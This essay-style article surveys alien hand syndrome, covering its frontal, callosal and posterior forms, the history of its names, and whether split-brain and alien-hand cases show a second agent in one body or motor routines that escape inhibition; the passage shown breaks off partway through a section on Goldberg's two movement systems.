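# Alien hand syndrome and conflict between the hands as evidence of more than one agent in a body

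## What the hand does and which brain injuries cause it

Alien hand syndrome is a rare neurological disorder in which one hand makes purposeful-looking movements that its owner did not intend. It most often follows a stroke or corticobasal degeneration, a slowly progressive brain disease, and sometimes follows brain surgery. The hand may grab a doorknob and not let go, or unbutton a shirt while the other hand is buttoning it. Patients are usually alert and know what they meant to do. Fisher (2000) reported in *Alien Hand Phenomena* that their reactions range from torment to amusement.

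One of the best-known cases comes from Andrew Akelaitis, who studied epileptic patients at the University of Rochester after surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of their brains. His *Studies on the Corpus Callosum* (1945) described two patients whose actions conflicted with what they wanted to do. The first, a woman, would put her clothes on with her right hand and pull them off with her left. She opened a door or a drawer with her right hand while her left pushed it shut. Sometimes her hands moved together and sometimes they alternated, so that a stocking went on and came off several times in a row.

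*Conflict of intentions due to callosal disconnection* (Nishikawa et al., 2001) describes a 41-year-old construction worker who had similar trouble after a stroke. At home, he would repeatedly open a sliding door with his right hand and immediately close it with his left, until he had to call his wife to get him through the doorway. In the car, his left hand selected reverse when he intended to go forward.

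In the third case, *The anarchic hand* (Della Sala, 2005) describes a dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, whose left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. A little later the same hand grabbed the ice cream her brother was eating. Her right hand intervened, the two hands fought, and the ice cream ended up on the floor. She apologised profusely and said the hand had a mind of its own.

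How many agents are acting in these scenes? An agent here is something that acts for its own ends, and how much organisation that takes is part of the dispute. A second agent in Mrs GP's body could certainly have stolen the ice cream, but perhaps something much simpler could have done it too.

### The anatomy

Each hemisphere of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so the right hemisphere moves the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. This matters for every case in the literature, because a patient's explanation of what he intended comes mostly from one side of the brain.

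The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres joining the brain's hemispheres and carries many of the signals between them. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut part or all of it, an operation called callosotomy. *Alien Hand*, a review by Mark (2025), cites a recent imaging study of patients after complete callosotomy in which resting activity in the two hemispheres no longer rose and fell together. Mark takes this as evidence that the hemispheres can work independently after the operation, though the study was not about alien hand and reported no cases of it.

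The other important region is the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two hemispheres face each other. It includes the supplementary motor area, which helps start intended actions and hold back actions triggered by the surroundings. Each hemisphere has its own supplementary motor area, so a one-sided injury can affect one hand and spare the other.

The anterior cerebral artery supplies both the medial frontal cortex and most of the corpus callosum, so a blockage or burst aneurysm there can injure both at once. Many of the cases in Fisher's review began this way. When both regions are injured, it is hard to tell which injury caused a symptom.

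### Grasping, conflict and drifting

Neurologists usually sort the syndrome into frontal, callosal and posterior forms.

In the frontal form, the hand reaches for nearby objects, grasps them and does not let go. Goldberg, Mayer and Toglia described two such patients in 1981, both after strokes in the territory of the left anterior cerebral artery. One woman's right hand would take hold of a doorknob, and she could not release it. The other patient's right hand picked up a pencil from the table and scribbled with it. Sometimes even an examiner struggles to free the object. The grasping can also be dangerous. Mark mentions a patient whose hand reached for a burning napkin until the other hand restrained it. This behaviour overlaps with utilization behaviour, in which people use whatever is in reach without feeling that the act is foreign.

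The typical injury is to the medial frontal cortex on the side opposite the affected hand. Della Sala and two colleagues reviewed 39 detailed cases in the early 1990s and found damage extending into this region in most of them. The frontal form has at most a tendency to affect the dominant right hand, although *When the diagnosis is in the patient's hand* (2024) assigns it to that hand. Fisher lists several patients whose left hands groped and clung after strokes on the right side of the brain.

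The callosal form is the one with intermanual conflict, in which one hand opposes, undoes or interferes with what the other is doing. In right-handed people, the interfering hand is nearly always the left. The injury is to the corpus callosum or the cortex next to it, generally further back than in the frontal form. *Alien Hand Syndrome Secondary to Acute Anterior Corpus Callosum Infarction* (Kaleel and Kaleel, 2026) describes a 50-year-old woman whose left hand, after a stroke in the corpus callosum, undid what her right hand had done as she dressed. Her speech and comprehension were intact, and her strength was normal except for a slightly weak left grip.

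"Conflict" is a slightly misleading word for everything the hand does in this form. Tanaka and colleagues watched one man closely after surgery for a burst aneurysm, and his left hand misbehaved in four distinct ways:

- It copied the right hand. When the right hand picked up an object, the left came over and grasped it too.
- It reversed the right hand's work. As he took his underpants down with the right hand, the left reached down and pulled them up.
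- It did something unrelated, such as unbuttoning his shirt while the right hand was picking his trousers up from the floor.
- It failed to take part. Asked to link his thumbs and index fingers in two interlocking circles, he found the left hand withdrawing as the right approached.

Only the reversals look like opposition, so an account of the syndrome that explains opposition alone leaves out most of what this man's hand did.

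The conflict doesn't always divide neatly between the hands. Akelaitis's first patient would fill a glass when she was thirsty and then pour the water out. She would half rise from a chair and suddenly want to sit down again. The construction worker's hands had almost stopped fighting after about two months, but by then he had begun to freeze on staircases because he would want to go down while he was going up. Nishikawa and colleagues call this a "conflict of intentions" and treat it as one part of what Akelaitis had described, since it can occur in patients whose hands never fight. *Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* (Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues, 2008) describes another variant in a patient with Marchiafava-Bignami disease, a condition linked to alcoholism that damages the corpus callosum. The patient's right hand would start an action on command and the left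 would help to complete it. Then the left hand would start to undo the result, and the right would help.

In the posterior form, the arm drifts or rises into the air, reaches inaccurately, and has lost much of its sensation. Levine and Rinn described the first such patient in 1986, after a stroke in the territory of the posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the back of the brain. Her left hand pinched her other arm and knocked off her glasses, and she talked to it to try to control it. The stroke had damaged the thalamus, a relay for sensation deep in the brain, and removed the left half of her visual field, so she could neither feel the arm moving nor see it. Fisher concluded that this condition was unrelated to the conflicts seen after callosal damage. Lost sensation could reasonably explain why an arm might wander, but it is harder to see how it explains pinching, and Mark says nobody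 has yet explained the more complex acts of the posterior form.

Some patients have a mixed form. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* (Qu, Gan and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a 57-year-old woman whose right hand grasped a comb and could not release it, while her left hand interfered when she combed her hair or ate. She had strokes in both the corpus callosum and the left frontal lobe, roughly what the anatomy would predict. The injury can also lie well outside the usual places. *Alien Hand Syndrome Following Pontine Hemorrhage* (2026) reports a mixed case after bleeding in the pons, part of the brainstem.

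The labels are also somewhat unreliable. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 72 published cases and assigns each a form. One 77-year-old woman, whose left hand escaped her control for half an hour after strokes in both parietal lobes, appears in the table twice, once as posterior and once as frontal. Another woman's right hand grasped objects and could not let go, with no conflict between the hands, which fits the frontal form. The table lists her as callosal, presumably because of where her stroke was. Some authors evidently classify by behaviour and others by lesion, so the totals for each form are somewhat doubtful.

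### Sorting by behaviour instead

Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, listed the individual behaviours described in the literature and checked three patients against the list repeatedly over the months after injury. This method also records which behaviours are absent. A case report normally mentions only what the hand did, so readers can't tell whether other behaviours were absent or just not reported.

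| Group of behaviours | Examples | Found in the three patients |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently purposeful movements | Groping, grasping, failing to let go, using objects unintentionally | Grasping in all three; unintended object use in none |
| Movements with no apparent goal | Arm rising by itself, repetitive movements, grabbing one's own body | Rising arm in all three |
| Uncontrolled movements involving both hands | Intermanual conflict, one hand copying the other | Copying in all three; conflict in two |
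| Signs of disconnection | Trouble performing learned gestures, failure to pass touch information between hemispheres | Trouble with gestures in all three |
| Other motor signs | Clumsiness, poor coordination of the two hands, trouble putting movements in order | All of these in all three |
| Feelings about the hand | Disowning it, talking to it as a person, restraining it | Disowning in none; personification in one; restraint in two |

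The three patients' damaged areas of grey matter did not overlap, but all three had disconnections in the white matter, the brain's wiring. These affected fibres crossing the corpus callosum, long tracts within a hemisphere, and the tract running down towards the spinal cord. Pacella and colleagues suggest that the syndrome's core behaviours are grasping, rising or mirrored movements and poor coordination of the two hands.

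Three patients are too few to establish the syndrome's core features, and the sample is narrow because all three had trouble with the left hand after vascular damage. Still, the absence of intermanual conflict from the list of core features is striking. One man's left hand grasped people and objects, rose into the air and copied his right hand for months, but the examiners never recorded conflict between his hands. The behaviour that most strongly suggests a second agent may therefore not be essential to the syndrome.

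### How the names arose

The terminology is a mess, and the reasons are worth knowing, because the early authors were often naming different things.

In 1900 the German neurologist Hugo Liepmann described a government official with apraxia, a failure to carry out learned or requested movements that is not due to weakness or tremor. The official made strange errors with one hand, and Liepmann also noted actions in which one hand worked against the other. In 1908 Kurt Goldstein reported a woman who said there must be an evil spirit in her left hand, which had once seized her by the throat.

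Akelaitis introduced the term "diagonistic dyspraxia" for one hand doing the opposite of what the other, intended hand does. His paper was published in March 1945, though Mark's 2025 review dates it to 1944. He thought psychological factors played a major part in the first patient's behaviour and that the second patient's was probably a variety of epilepsy. He did not blame the severed corpus callosum in either case. He had found almost no ill effects from the operation in about 30 patients, but Fisher points out that he had not used the special tests that reveal separation of the hemispheres.

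In 1972 two French neurologists, Brion and Jedynak, introduced the term *le signe de la main étrangère* (the sign of the foreign hand). Their patients had tumours or a vascular malformation affecting the corpus callosum. When one hand held the other out of sight, the patient failed to recognise the held hand as his own. This failure of recognition involves no unwanted movement, and later readers disagree about whether the patients had any. Aboitiz, Carrasco and colleagues state in *The alien hand syndrome* (2003) that none of them moved abnormally. Mark says that one of them wrote gibberish with his left hand and felt that somebody else had written it, which would make the term ambiguous from the start.

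The American neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen introduced the term "alien hand" into English in 1979 and changed its meaning. He used it for a hand that the patient finds foreign or just uncooperative, a milder problem related to what he called intermanual conflict. In 1981, Goldberg and colleagues applied the term to their stroke patients, which extended it to compulsive grasping. Later authors also used it for drifting arms. Mark (1997), in *Alien hand syndrome*, an encyclopedia article that he updated until 2017, called this broad usage regrettable because different mechanisms probably cause the different behaviours.

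In 1991, Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler proposed the term "anarchic hand" for unwilled but well-executed actions by a hand that the patient accepts as their own. They wanted to keep "alien hand" for the failure of recognition that Brion and Jedynak had reported. Their own patient's right hand picked up scalding coffee and did other things she had not willed, and she sometimes sat on it to keep it still. But she never doubted that it was hers, so "alien" seemed the wrong word. Bogen came to accept the new term, but most of the field did not. By Mark's count, more than 260 articles in the medical database PubMed use "alien hand" and 28 use "anarchic hand".

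### Agency and ownership

The sense of agency is the feeling of performing a movement, and the sense of ownership is the feeling that a body part is one's own. The two usually occur together, so people seldom notice the difference. But when a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the arm is his own and that the doctor is moving it.

A patient with an anarchic hand, in Della Sala's sense, still feels that the hand is their own (ownership) but not that they control what it does (agency). One patient in Fisher's review compared her left hand to a nasty child, but she knew it was her own and denied that it felt strange. Brion and Jedynak's patients, as Aboitiz and colleagues read them, had the reverse problem, since they failed to recognise a hand that was not doing anything unusual. Some people lose both ownership and agency, like the woman seen by Kaleel and Kaleel, who described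 a loss of ownership of her left hand as well as actions independent of her intent.

Patients seem rarely to deny outright that the hand is theirs, but recent authors disagree about whether such denial belongs in the definition. *When the diagnosis is in the patient’s hand* defines the syndrome partly by lost ownership, whereas *Alien Hand Syndrome Following Pontine Hemorrhage* defines it as a disorder of agency and motor control. Many case reports describe the movements in detail but never mention whether the patient felt an outside presence guiding the hand, and the word "alien" in a title is poor evidence that the patient was asked.

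Here "alien hand" covers the whole syndrome, whether or not the patient still feels that the hand is their own. Researchers have interpreted it in three main ways. The first is that the injury leaves a second agent in the body, which has its own goals and moves the hand. The second is that the hand is running a motor routine, a learned sequence of movements that an object or event can trigger once the brain can no longer inhibit it. The third is that there is still only one agent, but the injury has damaged its control over the hand and its awareness of controlling it.

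## The case for a second agent

The best evidence for a second agent comes from experiments on split-brain subjects, people whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum to control epilepsy. Roger Sperry described a typical experiment in 1968, which the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter uses to introduce the split-brain puzzle in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018). A man looks at the centre of a screen while a dollar sign flashes on the left and a question mark on the right. His right hemisphere receives information from the left side of his visual field, and his left hemisphere receives information from the right. When the experimenter asks what he saw, he mentions only the question mark. He then closes his eyes and draws what he saw with his left hand. He draws a dollar sign but, with his eyes still closed, says he has drawn a question mark. He corrects himself when he looks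 at the paper, and may add that he drew the dollar sign by mistake.

Something in this man registered the dollar sign and used his hand to report it, and it doesn't seem to be whatever was doing the talking. The argument for a second agent applies the same reasoning to the alien hand:

1. Each hemisphere, once disconnected from the other, can still perceive, choose an action and move a hand.
2. The alien hand's acts make sense given what the hemisphere controlling it knows.
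3. The hemisphere that produces speech has no access to the intention behind those acts.
4. So the acts have an author, and the author is not the one who is speaking.

The first premise has good support. In 1962 Bill Jenkins became the first patient in the modern series of split-brain operations. Afterwards, a psychologist asked him to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. He scored zero using both hands, but did it quickly using only his left. Animal experiments also support the premise. If surgeons also cut the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye supplies only one hemisphere, an animal can learn to pick Os over Xs with one eye open and Xs over Os with the other, and the two lessons don't interfere.

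*Alien Hand, Restless Brain* (Ridley et al., 2016) describes how some researchers have applied the second and third premises to alien hand. On this account, the movements are purposeful and reasonable given each hemisphere's abilities, and they seem alien because the intention behind them does not reach the other hemisphere.

The second premise is the weak one outside the laboratory. Sperry chose what each hemisphere received, so he could compare the drawing with the right hemisphere's input. Nobody has that information when an alien hand acts at home. The construction worker's right hemisphere may have produced a wish to stay in the room when his left hand shut the sliding door, but the only evidence for the wish is that the hand shut the door.

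Still, the two groups of patients overlap somewhat. Schechter notes that split-brain subjects often complain of continuing trouble with the left hand. It pushes away the paper they are reading, or picks up things at the supermarket that they don't intend to buy. They know the hand is theirs. If the right hemisphere can direct the left hand to draw a dollar sign, it could presumably direct the same hand to take groceries off a shelf.

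### Schechter's two agents

Schechter's empirical premise is that split-brain surgery divides consciousness, thought and the control of action between the hemispheres. Her theoretical premise is that such a division produces more than one psychological being. She writes that "two centers of agency means two agents" in a series of blog posts about her book, both titled *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*.

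Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. A person who thinks that a thinker is just an animal with certain abilities will count one thinker per body, whatever surgery has done to the brain. Schechter does not try to refute this position. She addresses people who already believe that psychological facts determine how many thinkers there are. For them, a thinker is a system whose states interact in the ways that make up thinking. For example, perceptions give rise to beliefs, and beliefs and desires give rise to intentions.

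The case then depends on how the states of the two hemispheres interact. Schechter calls an interaction indirect when it passes through action and perception. If I believe that my hairbrush is under the bed, the belief can cause me to see it, but only by getting me to look. Two people's minds can influence each other only indirectly. She argues that after the surgery, the two hemispheres also influence each other mostly indirectly.

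Her example in the first post is a subject who sees "KEY" flashed on the left and "RING" on the right. He says he saw "ring". His right hand picks out a picture of a ring, his left hand picks out a key, and neither chooses the picture of a keyring. If he watches his left hand point to the key, he may work out that the word on the left was "key". The information has then passed from one hemisphere to the other through pointing and looking, as it could between two people.

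Indirect interaction between two systems isn't enough to make them two thinkers, because it also happens constantly within one mind. Anyone who writes a shopping list and reads it later is interacting with themselves indirectly. Schechter therefore also requires each system to be complex enough that it would be a thinker if the other did not exist. An isolated visual system doesn't meet this requirement, since it has no desires and makes no decisions. Without the requirement, the argument would imply that every part of the brain that works somewhat independently is an agent.

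The condition also explains her choice of candidates. She calls the two agents R, the whole person minus the left hemisphere, and L, the whole person minus the right. People who have lost a hemisphere to surgery still think and act, which shows that something built like R or L can think. There is no comparable evidence for a bare hemisphere.

Schechter says that R and L are two agents only if each can make decisions independently of the other. Each need not be able to carry out its decisions alone, which would be hard in a shared body. Schechter (2012), in *Intentions and Unified Agency*, had already argued that the whole person is also a unified agent, because R's and L's intentions both have direct power over the same body. She therefore counts three agents, R, L and the whole person they make up, so a critic who insists that the patient is a single agent does not flatly contradict her.

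The most serious experimental challenge to the case for a second agent is a 2017 study by Pinto and colleagues. Their split-brain subjects could respond to a stimulus on either side equally accurately with either hand or in words, but performed at chance when comparing a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves a single agent who can act on what either hemisphere perceives.

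Schechter answers that each hemisphere might control both hands and perhaps a few spoken words, so the "wrong" hand could respond correctly without the hemispheres sharing information. The hemispheres might also cue each other through small movements, as when one shapes the hand to point and the other aims it. She accepts that the hemispheres still coordinate some movement directly, but thinks this happens well below the level at which intentions are formed.

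These replies preserve the two-agents claim but weaken the evidence for it. Schechter acknowledges that the original research papers never showed that split-brain subjects are simply unable to make crossed responses, despite what textbooks suggest, and that a complete inability seems typical only of the earliest period after surgery. The dollar-sign result is therefore less general than it looks. In a newer paper, which the University of Maryland announced in *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025), she grants that one of the two classic dissociations tends to diminish over time, and asks whether the surviving coordination of movement could amount to a kind of conscious unity. The evidence that subjects cannot compare the two sides has held up better. *A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025) also starts from the premise that subjects can identify both stimuli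 but cannot judge whether they match.

Schechter's claim also covers very few people. She names five split-brain subjects for whom she thinks it is true, though for one she says only "most likely", and a sixth for whom it does not seem to be true. She says even the clearest cases fall somewhere between two thinkers in one body and one ordinary thinker. Most people with an alien hand have never had split-brain surgery, and many still have part of the corpus callosum intact. Her argument gives some support, by analogy, to the idea of a second agent in these people, but she has not argued that each of them has two agents.

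### Why the speaker still says "I"

Split-brain subjects use "I" for what either side of the body does. Schechter reports that after the left hand acts unexpectedly, a subject may say "I didn't mean to do that" or "I must have done it unconsciously", but never "She did it". This is awkward for her two-agent view, because one would expect an agent who shared a body with another to notice.

Schechter's explanation is that sharing a body removes the usual way of noticing another agent. People tell themselves apart from others partly because each of them feels one body from the inside and can move only that body at will. R and L both feel and move the same body, so to L, an unwanted movement of the left hand is something L did without meaning to. She points out that people with addictions may quit and relapse several times within hours, and they ask what is wrong with them rather than conclude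 that someone else is in their body. Split-brain subjects have also lived with severe seizures, so they are used to losing control, and their brain surgery gives them an obvious explanation for anything odd.

In her view, this inability prevents R and L from being two persons. A person must be able to think of herself as the object of someone else's thoughts, which makes it possible to feel embarrassed in front of somebody. R cannot feel embarrassed in front of L, because R cannot pick L out as someone else. The two can only treat each other, and present themselves to everyone else, as parts of one person. Schechter makes the same distinction in *Animals, Agency, and Embodiment*, where she says that independent decisions don't require a separate body but an important kind of self-awareness does.

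But being an agent takes less than being a person. On her account, R is an agent if it forms intentions and acts on them, even if it has no idea that L exists. She therefore gives up the assumption that each person has exactly one mind, and keeps the impressions that a split-brain subject has two minds and that the subject is one of us. Washington University in St. Louis's *Splitting the difference*, an interview with her before the book came out, calls this a "reconciliation account".

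The explanation seems plausible, but it makes the speaker's testimony nearly useless for determining the number of agents. L would say "I" whether or not R existed, so neither the use of "I" nor the absence of complaints about a second agent is evidence against one. People with an alien hand also talk differently from split-brain subjects. Mrs GP said that her hand had a mind of its own, which is closer to "she did it" than anything Schechter reports from those subjects.

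### Conflict of intentions

The symptom that Nishikawa and colleagues named "conflict of intentions" stops or redirects the whole body. This makes it harder to dismiss than trouble with one hand, which a critic might say calls only for an explanation of that hand. Nishikawa and colleagues described three patients of their own and found four more in earlier reports: two by Akelaitis, one by Fukui and colleagues, and one by Chan and colleagues.

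| Patient | Damage to the corpus callosum | Onset | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker, 41 | Stroke affecting most of its length | About 8 weeks | Froze in corridors and on stairs for 10 to 20 minutes |
| Maintenance worker, 50 | Stroke in the rear half of its main part, on the left | About 4 weeks | Stuck at the top of a stepladder for many minutes |
| Waitress, 23 | Two operations for a brain tumour | About 2 months | Froze with a cup in the air until her mother moved her hand |
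| Akelaitis's first | Surgery, partial | 1 or 2 months | Set off for a window and found herself going to the door |
| Akelaitis's second | Surgery, complete | 1 or 2 months | Stood still, walked the wrong way, dressed and undressed repeatedly |
| Fukui's | Burst aneurysm, front half | About 1 month | Went back into the toilet straight after leaving it |
| Chan's | At least two strokes, also affecting the right medial frontal cortex | From 1 month | Stood still, went to unintended places |

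Besides having sudden wishes to go back down the stairs, the construction worker once could not choose between two things he wanted to do. His doctor found him stepping back and forth in a hospital corridor with a washbowl. He wanted to take a bath and go to the toilet, so he was going to the toilet with the washbowl. The maintenance worker would go to the lobby to smoke, feel some other, vague desire, return to his room and start again. "The more I want to move, the more I become frozen," he said. He had never had any conflict between his hands.

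The waitress's experience was different. Before the freezing began, her right hand had pressed the call button and grasped the bed sheet against her will, but she said the freezing upset her more. She could sit for hours in front of several outfits. When she started to do something, the desire vanished and her mind went blank. She gave evasive answers when the doctors asked whether she was aware of more than one intention.

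All seven patients had damage to at least half of the body (the main part) of the corpus callosum, and only Chan's had significant damage to the cortex. The damage included the rear part of the body in all but Fukui's patient, whose doctors had only a CT scan and may have missed some of the damage. The disconnection was partial in all but Akelaitis's second patient. The symptom took about four weeks or more to appear, though the reports on Akelaitis's and Fukui's patients don't give separate onset times for it and for conflict between the hands.

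The conflict also depended on the kind of action. The patients had trouble with actions they chose themselves but almost none when following an examiner's instructions, and a command from somebody else could end a freeze. Well-practised activities were usually unaffected too. Akelaitis's first patient could write and was very good at crossword puzzles, and his second could eat, smoke and play cards. The maintenance worker reported, "I experience conflict while I am thinking about doing something".

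The construction worker's halt on the stairs matters to the second-agent view because climbing takes both legs and both hemispheres, so losing control of his left hand would not have stopped him halfway up. Whatever opposed his climb seems to have competed with his decision to climb, at the level where a second agent would have to operate. The pattern also fits what little observers know about the daily lives of split-brain subjects. In the 1980s, Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie followed six of them for a few days and found behavioural oddities in all six. According to Washington University in St. Louis, some were so indecisive that making breakfast took hours. Schechter considers this study too ambiguous to prove her case, but it undermines the common claim that such people behave normally outside the laboratory.

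Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that the left hemisphere tends to maintain a purpose while the right responds to changes in the surroundings. Normally the corpus callosum lets the brain combine these tendencies. In their account, each tendency becomes exaggerated as the brain reorganises after partial disconnection. The medial frontal cortex is intact and holds back unwanted hand movements, so the rivalry shows up as competing desires. Nishikawa and colleagues contrast their patients, who were anxious and very self-critical, with patients with utilization behaviour, who are indifferent to what they do or make excuses for it.

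The construction worker could say what both desires were, which is a difficulty for counting these patients as two agents. If the wish to descend belonged to another agent, and the speaking hemisphere has no access to that agent's intentions, he should not have been able to report it. Nishikawa and colleagues answer that the surviving fibres may carry the right hemisphere's desires to the speaking hemisphere. That could be right, but it gives up the third premise of the argument. It also leaves a man who is aware of two desires and feels torn between them. Single agents often feel this way, though not usually for as long as the twenty minutes he spent on the staircase.

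Schechter contrasts Nishikawa's patients, who seem to be aware of both desires, with complete split-brain subjects, in whom she thinks neither side can introspect the other's. She could still argue that a little direct communication doesn't turn two minds into one. Her example is the Hogan twins, conjoined sisters whose brains join at the thalamus. One may be able to see what the other is looking at, yet nobody doubts that they are two thinkers. But the twins learned to tell themselves apart, and they have two faces and two voices. Without independent grounds for counting two minds, it is simpler to say that the construction worker had conflicting desires.

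The sample is also unusual. At least four of the seven patients had slurred or stuttering speech, and all five of the more recent ones had low IQ scores. Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that these people may have been especially vulnerable to this kind of division.

### Contradictory answers

Communication offers a cleaner test than movement, since an answer has a content that an observer can compare with another answer. Mark collects several cases in which patients contradicted themselves:

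- After a stroke in the corpus callosum, a patient said he had not seen a stimulus on his left, and nodded as he said it.
- A patient with damage beside the corpus callosum on both sides took a face-recognition test. One hand pointed to the wrong answer while the other pointed to the right one.
- A split-brain subject misnamed a colour, shook his head and then changed his answer.

All three cases are roughly what we would expect from two informed agents sharing one voice. The nodding patient's right hemisphere had received the stimulus, but the denial came from his left hemisphere, which had not. The head-shake looks like one hemisphere correcting the other by the only means it had. These cases are also hard to explain as a hand reaching for whatever is nearby, because a correct answer depends on information about the question. However, they are isolated reports, and people sometimes nod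 for emphasis while saying no.

Spoken self-contradiction is weaker evidence. The waitress would tell a friend that an outfit was no good when she meant to praise it, then apologise immediately. Akelaitis's first patient felt compelled to contradict everything her mother said. If only the left hemisphere can produce sentences, both the intended remark and its opposite came from it. Schechter says that the right hemisphere in some split-brain subjects seems to have learned to speak a little, but never in whole sentences. A defender of the second agent would have to say that the right hemisphere interfered with the left one's speech, and there is no direct evidence of that in either woman.

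Mark seems undecided between two explanations. He writes that callosal injury can divide consciousness and in effect produce "two independently functioning units", each able to plan, perceive and contemplate, and he thinks the contradictory communication fits this. But in his conclusions he suggests that the silent hemisphere may be reacting impulsively to movements started by the other, without evaluating the patient's needs. His evidence is that the left hand sometimes starts an action requested of the right hand before the right can move. Impulsive reaction is a better explanation for a hand that undoes buttons than for one that picks out the correct face.

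### Why the frontal hand falls outside the argument

Aboitiz and colleagues cite two groups of researchers, one led by Goldberg and the other by McNabb, who held that frontal damage is enough to cause an alien hand, even without a disconnected hemisphere. If so, a second hemisphere acting alone can't explain every case of the syndrome.

The view is best understood as applying only to the callosal form, not the frontal one. Schechter's claim concerns people with a severed corpus callosum, and Mark proposes his two units only for the callosal hand. He attributes the frontal hand to an injury that releases the parietal cortex on the same side, which is oriented towards exploring nearby space. Nishikawa and colleagues also distinguish the two by their triggers, since the callosal hand tends to act when the patient deliberately uses the other hand, whereas the frontal hand responds directly to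 things around it.

When the frontal form of the syndrome affects the right hand, the argument fails for another reason, because the left hemisphere produces both the act and the speech. A defender could propose a second agent within that hemisphere, but would have to show that some part of it could perceive, want and decide by itself, and no experiment on these patients has shown anything like that.

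Limiting the view to callosal cases is reasonable, but some patients don't fit the division. Goldberg and colleagues described a woman with left frontal damage who was taking off her glasses with her left hand when her right hand came up to keep them on. They suggested that damage to the front of the corpus callosum might have caused this, which would make it a conflict between the hands. But if her left hemisphere controlled speech, the speaker should have regarded the interfering right hand's act as her own.

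A second agent also doesn't explain everything that follows damage to the corpus callosum alone. Aboitiz and colleagues had a patient with bleeding there and no other injury visible on a brain scan. When the examiners told her to do something with one hand, the other hand did it, and the examiners sometimes had to hold that hand down. This happened with both hands and lasted for months. A second agent who heard the instruction might have obeyed it with the other hand, but that would not explain why the requested hand stayed still.

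## The case for motor routines that escape inhibition

At dinner, Mrs GP's left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth. A second agent with its own tastes probably would not have wanted them, but they were within reach, and moving things from the table to the mouth is one of the most practised movements people make.

On the second reading of alien hand, a motor routine that escapes inhibition is enough to explain the hand's movements. Objects constantly prompt actions. When a person sees a cup, the brain begins to prepare a grasp, whether or not the person is thirsty. An intact brain suppresses most of these movements before they start, and an injury can remove the suppression for one hand. The hand's movements look purposeful because the patient once learned them for a purpose, but neither the patient nor a second agent has that purpose now.

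The view that motor routines escape inhibition covers the frontal form of alien hand syndrome, which the argument for a second agent leaves out. If the injury has removed inhibition, the explanation applies whether or not the hemisphere moving the hand is also the one that speaks.

### How routines compete

The idea draws on a general model of everyday action that Norman and Shallice proposed in *Attention to Action* (1980). They wanted to explain how people can type or drive without attending to each movement, and why people sometimes do something absurd when their attention lapses.

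Their model has two levels. The lower level consists of learned routines, which they call schemas. Each routine has an activation value that rises and falls, and the routine runs once its value passes a threshold. Several influences determine the value:

- A larger routine activates its parts. Starting to drive activates the routines for steering, braking and overtaking.
- The surroundings activate a routine to the extent that they match its trigger conditions.
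- Other active routines can inhibit it, especially if they need the same muscles.
- The person's longer-term motives favour some routines over others.

The upper level is a supervisory system, which applies deliberate attention. People need it to plan, to correct mistakes, to do something new or dangerous, and to resist a habit or temptation. It can raise or lower a routine's activation, but it can't select a routine directly. A strong enough trigger can therefore override a deliberate intention even in a healthy person.

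Norman and Shallice give everyday examples of unintended actions that nobody would explain by proposing a second agent. Someone who went to the garage to drive to work ended up in gardening clothes and Wellington boots. One of the two psychologists decided against another bite of a very rich dessert, let his attention slip, and ate it. They also cite William James's description of a person who began changing for dinner and finished up ready for bed.

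They add that the gardener may also have wanted to avoid work. Neither this wish nor the sight of the boots had to be enough alone, since together they could push the routine over its threshold. The same could be true of Mrs GP and her brother's ice cream. If her hand's movement reflected an appetite, that appetite could have been her own.

The model also suggests why an alien hand is hard to stop. Once a routine starts, it keeps running even if its activation falls, until it finishes, something blocks it, or the person actively switches it off. Stopping a movement also takes a routine, which has to win the competition like any other. Goldberg's patient may have been unable to release the doorknob because letting go is a separate action that her intention could not start.

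### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sight of a nearby cup raises the activation of the grasping routine to 0.6, and that the routine runs if its total activation exceeds 0.5. The person doesn't want the cup, so inhibition subtracts 0.4, which leaves 0.2 and keeps the routine from running.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | From the sight of the cup | Inhibition | Total | Result |
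|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy hand, cup close by | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Hand stays still |
| Inhibition lost, cup close by | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Hand grasps the cup |
| Inhibition lost, cup across the room | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Hand stays still |
| Inhibition weakened, cup close by | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Hand stays still, just |

The first two rows differ only in whether inhibition is present. Neither the patient nor a second agent has a new wish for the cup. The third row shows why a hand without inhibition would still not grab everything in sight. In the fourth row, a little extra activation, perhaps because the patient is thirsty, would be enough to start the grasp. A patient whose inhibition is only partly damaged could therefore have normal control of the hand most of the time.

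Real models are more complicated. Cooper and Shallice's *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* describes a working computer model in which many routines compete at once for activation within a hierarchical network.

Norman and Shallice also predicted that if frontal lobe damage removed the supervisory system, patients would be unable to stop repeating a routine that was much stronger than its rivals, and would be easily distracted when several routines were about equally strong. People with frontal damage show both problems. In a card-sorting test, for instance, they tend to keep sorting by the old rule even after the examiner tells them it is wrong. These findings support the model because it explains two seemingly opposite symptoms with a single fault.

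But the supervisory system guides the whole person, so losing it should affect both hands and leave the patient with few plans for the alien hand to disrupt. Yet people with an alien hand usually know exactly what they want to do, and they can often do it with the other hand. This explanation therefore requires a fault that affects one side of the body and leaves the person's intentions intact.

### Goldberg's two systems

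Goldberg (1985) proposed such a fault in *Supplementary motor area structure and function*. He argued that each hemisphere has two movement systems. The medial system, which includes the supplementary motor area, handles actions that start from the person's own plans. It works by prediction, so it can run a practised sequence without checking each step by eye. The lateral system, further out on the frontal lobe, handles responses to the surroundings. It depends heavily on vision and uses external input to guide each movement.

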